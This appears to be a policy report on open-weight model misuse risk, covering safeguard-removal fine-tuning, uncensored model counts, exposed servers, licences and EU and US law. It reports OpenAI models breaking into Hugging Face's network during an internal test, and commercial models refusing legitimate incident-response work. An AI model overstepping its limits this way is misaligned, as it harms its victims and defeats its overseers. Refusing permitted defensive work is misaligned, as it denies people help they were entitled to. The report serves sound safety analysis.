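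| Tests | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Generally the best, but often by little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
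| Five simulated computer networks | Neither succeeded without hints | No comparison |

The developer has to attack its own model because testing only the released version can make it look harmless. On one biology test, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI released scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after the additional training it did better than the experts.

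The extra training made less difference to hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed because it managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one working on a live network would risk being noticed.

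OpenAI used the results to answer two questions about the release. The first, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), was whether attackers could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The altered model mostly failed to match o3, which was itself below High.

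The second question was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models, and wrote that the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

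The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. But the study may understate the danger, because the researchers had limited specialist data, used fairly simple tools, and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. In later years, attackers will also have better methods to use on the same published weights.

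Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if every developer measures its model's marginal risk against the latest open release, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing. They recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

OpenAI also chose the attacks and made the final decision itself, although SecureBio ran some of the evaluations and other outside groups commented on the work. It published the study on the day it released the model, too late for critics to affect that decision.

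### Who else runs such tests

Very few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, and looked for any mention of five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Model families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
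| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages for safety | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and derivatives | 0 |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers free software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, also found no public sign that the leading developers test them rigorously, though a developer may have done more than it reported.

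In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, became the second developer known to have reported such a study. It released Inkling, an open-weight model, under a licence that allows commercial use (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published about two weeks after the release, describes the lab's safety testing.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests, studied what further training could bring out, and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI, one of CarperAI's partners in 2022, looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI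 used the same marginal-risk standard, and the same weakness applies here.

No consortium or public institute seems to have published a comparable worst-case test before releasing a model for general use. The *Deep Ignorance* project comes closest, since a non-profit and a government institute attacked their own models before releasing them. But those were research models without instruction tuning, built to test a defence, and the two organisations were not using the results to decide whether a widely useful model was safe to release.

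Expectations may be changing. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with hostile training necessary before any open-weight release. Z.ai helped write that recommendation, although its GLM-4.5 report was one of the nine that mentioned no such test. However, there is no agreed way to run these tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

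### Whether a consortium could afford it

Filtering is cheap for a group already training a base model. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, that is less than $6,000. If the cost is proportional to the amount of text, filtering the 1.4 trillion tokens in the 2022 plan would have cost about $15,000.

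A mistake in the filter would be the larger expense, because a team may discover it only after a long training run and would then have to start again or release a model it knows to be flawed. EleutherAI also had help that not every project can count on. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors for developing the filters, and the tampering experiments ran on a British public computing cluster.

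Basic tampering tests also cost little. Each of the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost less than $100 at the same price. *TamperBench* is free to download, and a consortium with time on a public supercomputer could run its full set of attacks, which takes up to 360 runs per model. The low price also helps attackers, who would pay no more than the testers.

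A test like OpenAI's would be expensive for a consortium. Spending $1 million on processor time to imitate the attacker that Wallace and colleagues had in mind would equal more than a third of the $2.75 million that Ai2 estimated for Olmo 3. The consortium would also need good data and specialists. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and 12 experts then took the test to provide a human score. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think the price of good data may hold back attackers too, more than the price of computing does.

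Most consortia could probably justify a smaller test than trying to make their model as dangerous as possible. If the model is much weaker than open models already in circulation, they could remove its refusals in a secure setting and compare it with those models on existing tests of dangerous knowledge. This would cost far less, but it could miss abilities that only more training would reveal. A consortium planning a stronger model would do better to involve a government institute before training begins, as EleutherAI did, because the consortium can still change the training text then.

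## What has been observed of released models in use

Tests before release can estimate what people could do with a model, but it is harder to find out what they actually do with it, especially for a project that has published its weights and can't see the requests. Most evidence about open-weight models in use therefore comes from outsiders, who count servers left open to the internet and modified copies posted on sharing sites.

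### What a closed provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The first began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a virus so that it spread more easily and escaped the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines, but the applicants planned to do this work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

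A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days and then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic knew of this change because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code.

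In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help. Filters on the company's stronger models had kept this work on its weakest ones, a restriction that a project can't impose on users once it has published its model's weights.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so these are cases of worrying use, not foiled attacks. The company chose the cases itself and withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check them. Its commercial interest is also relevant, because it argues that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological abilities.

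Even the provider of a closed model misses a lot of misuse. Some customers used Claude through services that kept no record of their requests, and resellers mixed the traffic of unrelated people in one account. Two projects on toxins went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its filter for known weapons with catastrophic potential. In a separate case, a defence researcher in China used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts but could not cut off the second model.

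Numbers from closed providers also need careful interpretation. Anthropic based a separate analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. A higher number of banned accounts the next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

### What a project that publishes weights can see

Hugging Face counts downloads for each model's page but does not publish how many people downloaded the model. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the count also leaves out people who use a model through a hosting company or get a copy from another site.

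A project can also look for derivative models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the use of open models, relies on a tag that records which model a derivative came from. It leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies repackaged to run on people's own computers. This is sensible for measuring which models developers build on, but a project watching for misuse would need to include the repackaged copies, since they are made to run where nobody else can see the requests.

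Some use of open-weight models can be monitored, because a company that hosts one can log requests and ban customers just as Anthropic does, although the model's developer may never hear about it. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models from China. People who want a model without safeguards probably go elsewhere, since only one of OpenRouter's 529 models was a version with its safeguards removed when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025.

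Most evidence of how people use models on their own machines is anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions someone in an extremist chat room who claimed to have used a modified model to research an attack. The only evidence for this is the person's own claim, whereas the provider of a closed model could have searched its logs for the conversation.

### Counts of copies without safeguards

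Earlier experiments showed that people can remove a model's refusals. Three studies have tried to count how many have done so and shared the result on Hugging Face. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues started with models and datasets they had already labelled and used the links between models to infer which others lacked safeguards. Sokhansanj searched names and descriptions for words suggesting that safeguards had been removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) combined a word search with a full search of 15 prolific accounts, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the results.

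| Study | Data | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 models | Includes base models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | Published October 2025 | 8,608 model pages | Misses models with neutral names and descriptions |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies | Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand |

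These counts can't show a trend because each study counted something different. Lin and colleagues counted an ordinary base model from Mistral AI, which had more than 19 million downloads. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude would have counted as a model without safeguards under their definition at release, before anyone had altered it.

The labels seem to reflect real differences in how the models behave. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 models and confirmed that all of them lacked safeguards. But a model can comply and still give a useless or wrong answer, so neither test measures how much the models would help a criminal.

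10a Labs' figures are the best evidence on whether anyone can withdraw such a model. Other people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on an ordinary computer. Three accounts had made 52% of these copies. One of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but according to 10a Labs, copies of them are still circulating. After a program that automates making originals appeared in late 2025, the number of new ones rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

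10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Together the projects had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. That averages only about seven each, so many may have hardly any users. The search covered only Hugging Face and public GitHub projects. A criminal group that modified a model and kept it private would not appear in any of the three studies.

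### Scans of exposed servers

Many people run open-weight models with a program that turns a computer into a server. The program has no built-in password protection, and some common ways of installing it leave the server open to the internet. Researchers can find these servers by trying every internet address.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, surveyed open Ollama servers daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, missing three days. They asked each server which models it held and which version of Ollama it was running, but sent no prompts. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, of which 16,059 were open on the last day, compared with 10,473 on the first. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day, and the median was five days.

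SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 175,000 servers in 130 countries over 293 days, with a persistent core of 23,000 producing most of the activity. Like the 152,137, the 175,000 is a running total, not the number of servers open at one time. SentinelLABS found that nearly half the servers were set up to let a model run code or use other systems, so a stranger who took control of one could do more harm.

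A server can be reachable online without letting strangers use its model. In a test described in Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), researchers sent two harmless questions to about 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 (14%) responded to at least one.

The scans also miss a great deal. Xu and colleagues could not see machines behind a firewall, servers that used a different connection setting, or models run with any other program. They counted addresses, which can change, so they may have counted one machine several times over a year. Most importantly, they could see which models people had installed but not what anyone asked them. An exposed server is usually a sign of carelessness, and its owner may be more likely to be a victim of misuse than to be responsible for it.

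### A defence that needed an open-weight model

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI system broke into part of the company's network, stole credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* reported that OpenAI traced the attack several days later to two of its own models, which it had been running with reduced safety requirements in an internal test.

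According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, using the providers' APIs. This involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. CBS News reported that the models that refused included Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

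Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The model helped staff work out the order of events, find which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had handled the requests.

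This is a strong example because people with an urgent, legitimate need tried the closed models first, without success. But it is one case, and the only source for the time saved is Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. A closed provider could have solved the problem by approving security teams in advance. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, although NVIDIA and others soon used it to campaign for open models.

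The case shows that a developer's control over a closed model can hinder honest users, and that OpenAI's control over its own models did not prevent the attack. It does not show that open-weight models give defenders an overall advantage, because the same ability to interpret attack commands can help an attacker write them.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

GLM-5.2 was also the strongest open-weight model in a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models that performed about as well, then used the difference in release dates to measure how far the open models lagged.

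AISI tested models on separate security tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. The 70 tasks ranged from beginner level to work requiring ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In the simulated attack that AISI describes in most detail, a model had to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

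In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The new range of four to seven months applies only to GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not been among the best.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI only had to repeat the request a few times.

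The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter than estimated. The estimate covers only the past lag in cyber abilities, and AISI warned that open-weight developers may not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

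### Marginal risk, step by step

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked how much risk their models would add beyond that of existing models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) had set out six steps for answering such questions. They thought that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, and that there was too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

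To define the threat, suppose a criminal with some technical skill wants to break into a small company's network and steal its customer data. They might use a modest consortium model, such as a tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter Prelude, or one of the strongest open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2.

The **existing risk** is what the criminal could do without open models. Data theft is an old crime, and criminals also misuse closed models. Anthropic described an extortion group that used Claude and went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours.

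The third step covers **existing defences**. Companies can update their software and watch for intruders, and a closed provider can ban the criminal's accounts. Bans interrupt the work but are a weak defence against someone who can open new accounts, and they have no effect on a model running on the criminal's own machine.

The two models differ most at the fourth step, the **evidence of marginal risk**. If the criminal simply uses the best model available, the ability that a new release adds is

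added ability = max(s, m) − s

where s is the ability of the strongest model that the criminal can already run unseen, and m is the ability of the new one. To take invented numbers, suppose the strongest existing model completes 11 steps of an attack. A consortium model that completes 3 adds max(11, 3) − 11, which is 0. A new model that completes 15 adds 4.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Prelude or Apertus like AISI's, but either is very unlikely to match GLM-5.2 at hacking. A modest consortium model therefore probably adds almost nothing to this threat. GLM-5.2 added to it in June, because it was better than V4-Pro on both kinds of test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then added more. British and American government testers found that it outperformed GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without objecting, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide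 margin* reports.

The fifth step asks how **easily people can defend themselves** against the added risk. Hugging Face could use an open-weight model for its defence because it had skilled staff and powerful machines, which a small company usually lacks. Many people don't even install updates. Xu and colleagues followed servers with outdated software across five known security flaws, and in no case had more than 2.9% upgraded at the same address by the end of the study. (Many other addresses disappeared, and some of their owners may have upgraded elsewhere.)

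The formula assumes that ability is a single number and that the criminal can run any open model. But a small model that works on a laptop may help someone who can't afford the hardware for GLM-5.2. A consortium model could also be the best available at one task. If it wrote better Latvian than any model that is stronger overall, it could increase the risk of email fraud in Latvia without increasing the risk of network attacks.

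### What the lag does to the older argument

People who argued that open models add little risk usually compared them with search engines and ordinary software. Kapoor and colleagues applied their own method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low at the time. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is much harder to defend for GLM-5.2, which can carry out a series of attack steps that a search engine could at most describe.

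If a closed provider's filters and bans have any effect, an open-weight model with the same ability removes an obstacle for criminals. A second version of the argument, that open models add little because closed ones are better, therefore works only if criminals can use the closed models freely. AISI's estimate implies that defenders have about four to seven months to prepare after a closed model first reaches a given level.

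For the jump in April 2026, that period would have ended between August and November. The evidence on whether it did is mixed. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came close to Anthropic's Mythos at producing working attacks.

A modest consortium model still adds little to the risk of network attacks, but the reason is now that much stronger models are already in circulation. That reason doesn't apply if a consortium plans to compete with the strongest open models, as the EU-backed EUROPA project may.

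### Company-built and consortium-built models

Nearly all this evidence is about models that companies built. In 10a Labs' data, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral AI's models and Alibaba's Qwen account for roughly three-quarters of the modified models and copies. The ten most common models in Xu and colleagues' scans all came from companies, and the most common was a tiny version of Hugging Face's SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. AISI tested only company models, and Hugging Face used one to defend itself.

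These models probably dominate the counts because people who modify models mostly choose popular ones, which is how 10a Labs explains Qwen's growing share. The same reasoning suggests that people have modified consortium models less often, but none of the studies gives a figure for Apertus, BLOOM or any other consortium model.

A small number of modified consortium models could easily have gone unidentified. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for 6.3% of its entries. The largest family in the server scans was "llama", with 46% of the models observed. That label describes a design that other developers also use, so the family could include some consortium models.

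The public record of how consortium models are used consists mostly of download counts and, as with Apertus, the few users who have identified themselves. Nobody seems to have published a documented case of serious harm from one of these models, but that is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the developers can't see most of the use.

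## Licences, hosting rules and laws that govern misuse

A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw anyone's access to them, but it can sue someone for breaking its licence. Hosting sites can delete files, and governments can set rules for developers and punish those who break them. But all of them have to learn about misuse before they can respond to it, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine.

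### What the licences forbid

Open-source software licences let people use a program for any purpose. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed licences that would instead let AI developers forbid certain uses of their systems and enforce those limits in court, as a supplement to legislation. BigScience released BLOOM under a responsible AI licence (RAIL) in 2022, and BigCode later did the same for StarCoder.

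| Licence | Example | Limits on use | What people must pass on with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | OpenAssistant's Pythia models, most Qwen models | None | The licence and copyright notices |
| BigScience RAIL | BLOOM | Bans include giving medical advice and posting generated text without saying a machine wrote it | The same restrictions |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | StarCoder | Bans include generating malware | The same or similar restrictions, and a model card at least as good |
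| Llama community licence | Meta's Llama | A usage policy with bans on illegal weapons and malware, and a rule that companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | A copy of the agreement |

Much of what BigScience and Meta forbid is already illegal in most countries. Their restrictions add most to the law when a use is legal but risky, as medical advice from BLOOM might be. Meta's rule about very large companies protects its business and has little to do with misuse.

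These licences spread quickly at first. In late September 2022, 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that RAIL had become the second most common type of licence there. Image generators accounted for much of the growth, because Stable Diffusion used a RAIL licence.

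Restrictions are less common among the most popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Documentation for only 106 (21.2%) mentioned an acceptable-use policy, while 307 models (61.4%) had permissive licences. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it.

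### Why use restrictions are hard to enforce

An open-source software licence relies on copyright. The owner lets people copy the program on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them may be copying it illegally. Chae and colleagues doubt that this works for model weights, because copyright protects human authorship and a training algorithm sets the weights. Courts have not settled the question, but they may decide that nobody owns a copyright in weights.

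A developer could rely on contract law instead, but it would have to show that the user had agreed to the terms. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A download page that makes people accept the terms first should give the developer a stronger case, though probably not against someone who got the weights from another site.

A usage policy conflicts with a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which gives users broad rights for any purpose. Chae and colleagues therefore think the licence would often override the policy. Alibaba might then have trouble enforcing its usage policy for Qwen, even against someone who had read it.

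A developer with a valid claim still has to discover the misuse. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls for better ways to check whether people follow these licences. A consortium also has to decide which member would sue. CarperAI's partners never decided this, and a lab that has stopped work is unlikely to sue. No court seems to have ruled against a user for breaking a model's use restrictions.

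Licences may still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they are much less likely to stop criminals, who already risk harsher penalties than those for breaching a licence.

### Whether restrictions survive in derivatives

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested whether developers keep a model's licence restrictions when they use it in their software. They searched GitHub for code that ran any of about 9,100 popular models and found 136,375 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project had replaced the model's restrictive terms with permissive ones. For models whose licences restrict particular uses of AI, only 0.4% of links led to a project with the same type of licence.

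The second figure is less serious than it looks, because the model's original terms could still apply to anyone who runs it. A project's licence usually covers its own code, and that code may just download the model from Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues treat the change as a violation because AI licences commonly require developers to include the original terms. Their result is good evidence that people who install these applications often get no notice of the restrictions, but it doesn't measure how many of them violate those restrictions.

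Derivative models offer a closer test because they usually contain altered versions of the original weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that when licences change, they tend to change from commercial to permissive or "copyleft" ones, which require people to share their changes on the same terms. Changes involving Google's Gemma licence, for example, tend to be away from it, even though it requires anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The study suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

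### Gates and takedowns

A hosting site can remove a model without going to court because the files are on its own servers. In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. This is one of the few recorded cases of anyone enforcing a model licence. Licence restrictions can give a host grounds to act against dangerous models, but the host may also use them against politically sensitive material.

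Sites can also set conditions on downloads. Hughes and colleagues describe two that BigCode used for its data. Anyone could download The Stack, its collection of public code, after accepting the terms of use. Researchers had to apply for access to the samples in which workers had marked passwords and personal details, and the maintainers decided each case.

The terms for The Stack also required people who downloaded it to update their copies to the latest usable version, from which BigCode would remove any code whose owners had opted out. Anyone who shared a copy had to pass on the same terms. By 3 May 2023, The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times, but Hughes and colleagues describe no way to check whether people kept their copies up to date.

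A consortium could put the same duty in a model licence. That would help honest users, who might otherwise keep running a faulty version because nobody had told them to replace it. Someone who wanted the old version because of its fault would ignore the duty.

Access restrictions also fail once somebody leaks the files, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, and taking a model down doesn't delete existing copies. Removing a model's page is therefore most effective in the first hours, before many people have downloaded it.

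### What EU law requires of open models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU. The European Commission explains how it interprets the law in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. This category is for the most advanced models, whose effects could reach across the EU market. The Commission can also include a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are similar.

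The approximation used for Chinchilla, six operations per parameter per token, shows where some models fall:

| Model | Training operations | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's filtered biology models | 2.3 × 10²² | Below the general-purpose threshold |
| CarperAI's planned 70-billion-parameter model | 5.9 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| A 400-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk |

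CarperAI's planned model would have fallen below the threshold for the strictest rules by a factor of about 17. EUROPA, the EU-backed consortium planning a model with more than 400 billion parameters, may well have to follow them. The last row assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some, which lowers the total.

The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but never if they have systemic risk:

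| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
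| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption exists because open-source models help research and are already fairly transparent. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, including its capabilities and limitations. Because the provider doesn't have to publish the training data, the Commission still requires a summary of it.

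The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without payment. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a licence, which would have ruled out StableVicuna. Special terms for companies with many users also disqualify it, which appears to rule out Llama.

The European Commission accepts licence restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided they are proportionate and don't discriminate. Some responsible AI licences could therefore qualify as open source under the AI Act. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use, so a model could be open source under the Act but not under that definition.

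A project can also check users' identities before they download a model, as long as it doesn't unfairly exclude people, for instance by country. But if it collects personal data for anything except the model's security, the Commission treats this like charging a price, and the project loses the exemption.

The last row matters most for misuse. Most consortium models were probably trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so these provisions don't require their developers to red-team them or test them after tampering. This may be reasonable for models that add little to what criminals can already do, but training compute is a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on specialist biology data might need more testing than a larger general one.

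### Who answers for a joint or modified model

If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission will usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider. It decides case by case, though, and the provider may sometimes be the consortium itself. Uploading a model to Hugging Face doesn't make Hugging Face the provider.

Under this rule, an official looking into CarperAI's consortium could at least have started with one member, presumably CarperAI itself. OpenGPT-X's grant agreement would have made the question much easier to answer.

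Volunteers also may not know whether the Act covers them. It applies when someone supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they charge nothing, and a project like OpenAssistant might argue that its release was not commercial. The guidelines leave such questions to the EU's general guidance on product rules and the facts of each case.

Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if

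modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

If the original figure is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. New providers have to document only their changes and the data they added, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the full duties for such models apply.

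A consortium would not become a provider under the rule if it only tuned an existing base model on InstructGPT's scale, using less than 2% of the original computation. This would be true even if the tuning entirely changed which requests the model refused.

Removing safeguards takes even less computation. The longest attacks on EleutherAI's filtered models used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, roughly one six-hundredth of what the rule would require. Someone who strips a model's refusals and posts the result will almost never become a provider by doing so.

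The Commission set the limit high to avoid burdening everyone who adapts a model. It expects few modifications to reach the limit now and more to reach it later. The rule makes sense for paperwork, but it has a serious gap as a measure of danger, because a change that takes little compute can have a large effect on misuse. People who use a modified model for a crime can still be prosecuted, and the guidelines don't affect other EU laws, including those on liability.

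### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's AI Act help service, it can request information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, and make a provider restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A recall order would have little effect on open weights that people had already downloaded.

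The Commission says it will talk to providers first and use these powers if that isn't enough. It has few staff; shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

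The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

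Other requests covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. The developer of an open-weight model would find a request about monitoring hard to answer.

These requests are better evidence of compliance than the law itself, and they show that many companies were late with a basic duty. Open projects may have done better. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that Hugging Face had published a detailed summary of its training data, while leading commercial developers were slow to publish theirs. But a data summary reveals little about safety, and the companies' replies to the requests don't seem to be public. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model provider yet.

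Outsiders have limited ways to start an investigation. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. An independent researcher who finds that an open model's provider has broken the rules may belong to neither group.

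### The US position

US federal policy on releasing models is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a process for evaluating the most advanced models, in which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, the order says this provision doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Early access matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because testers may find faults before anyone has a copy.

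California requires developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, so hardly any consortium could reach it with its present resources.

The federal government also has stronger powers, such as the export controls it used in June to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order would have had much less effect if Anthropic had already published the weights.

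Much of the US debate concerns Chinese models. Mint reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese firms found to be conducting distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers without permission. Some officials were also reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Meanwhile, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), the government was promoting American open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

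### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

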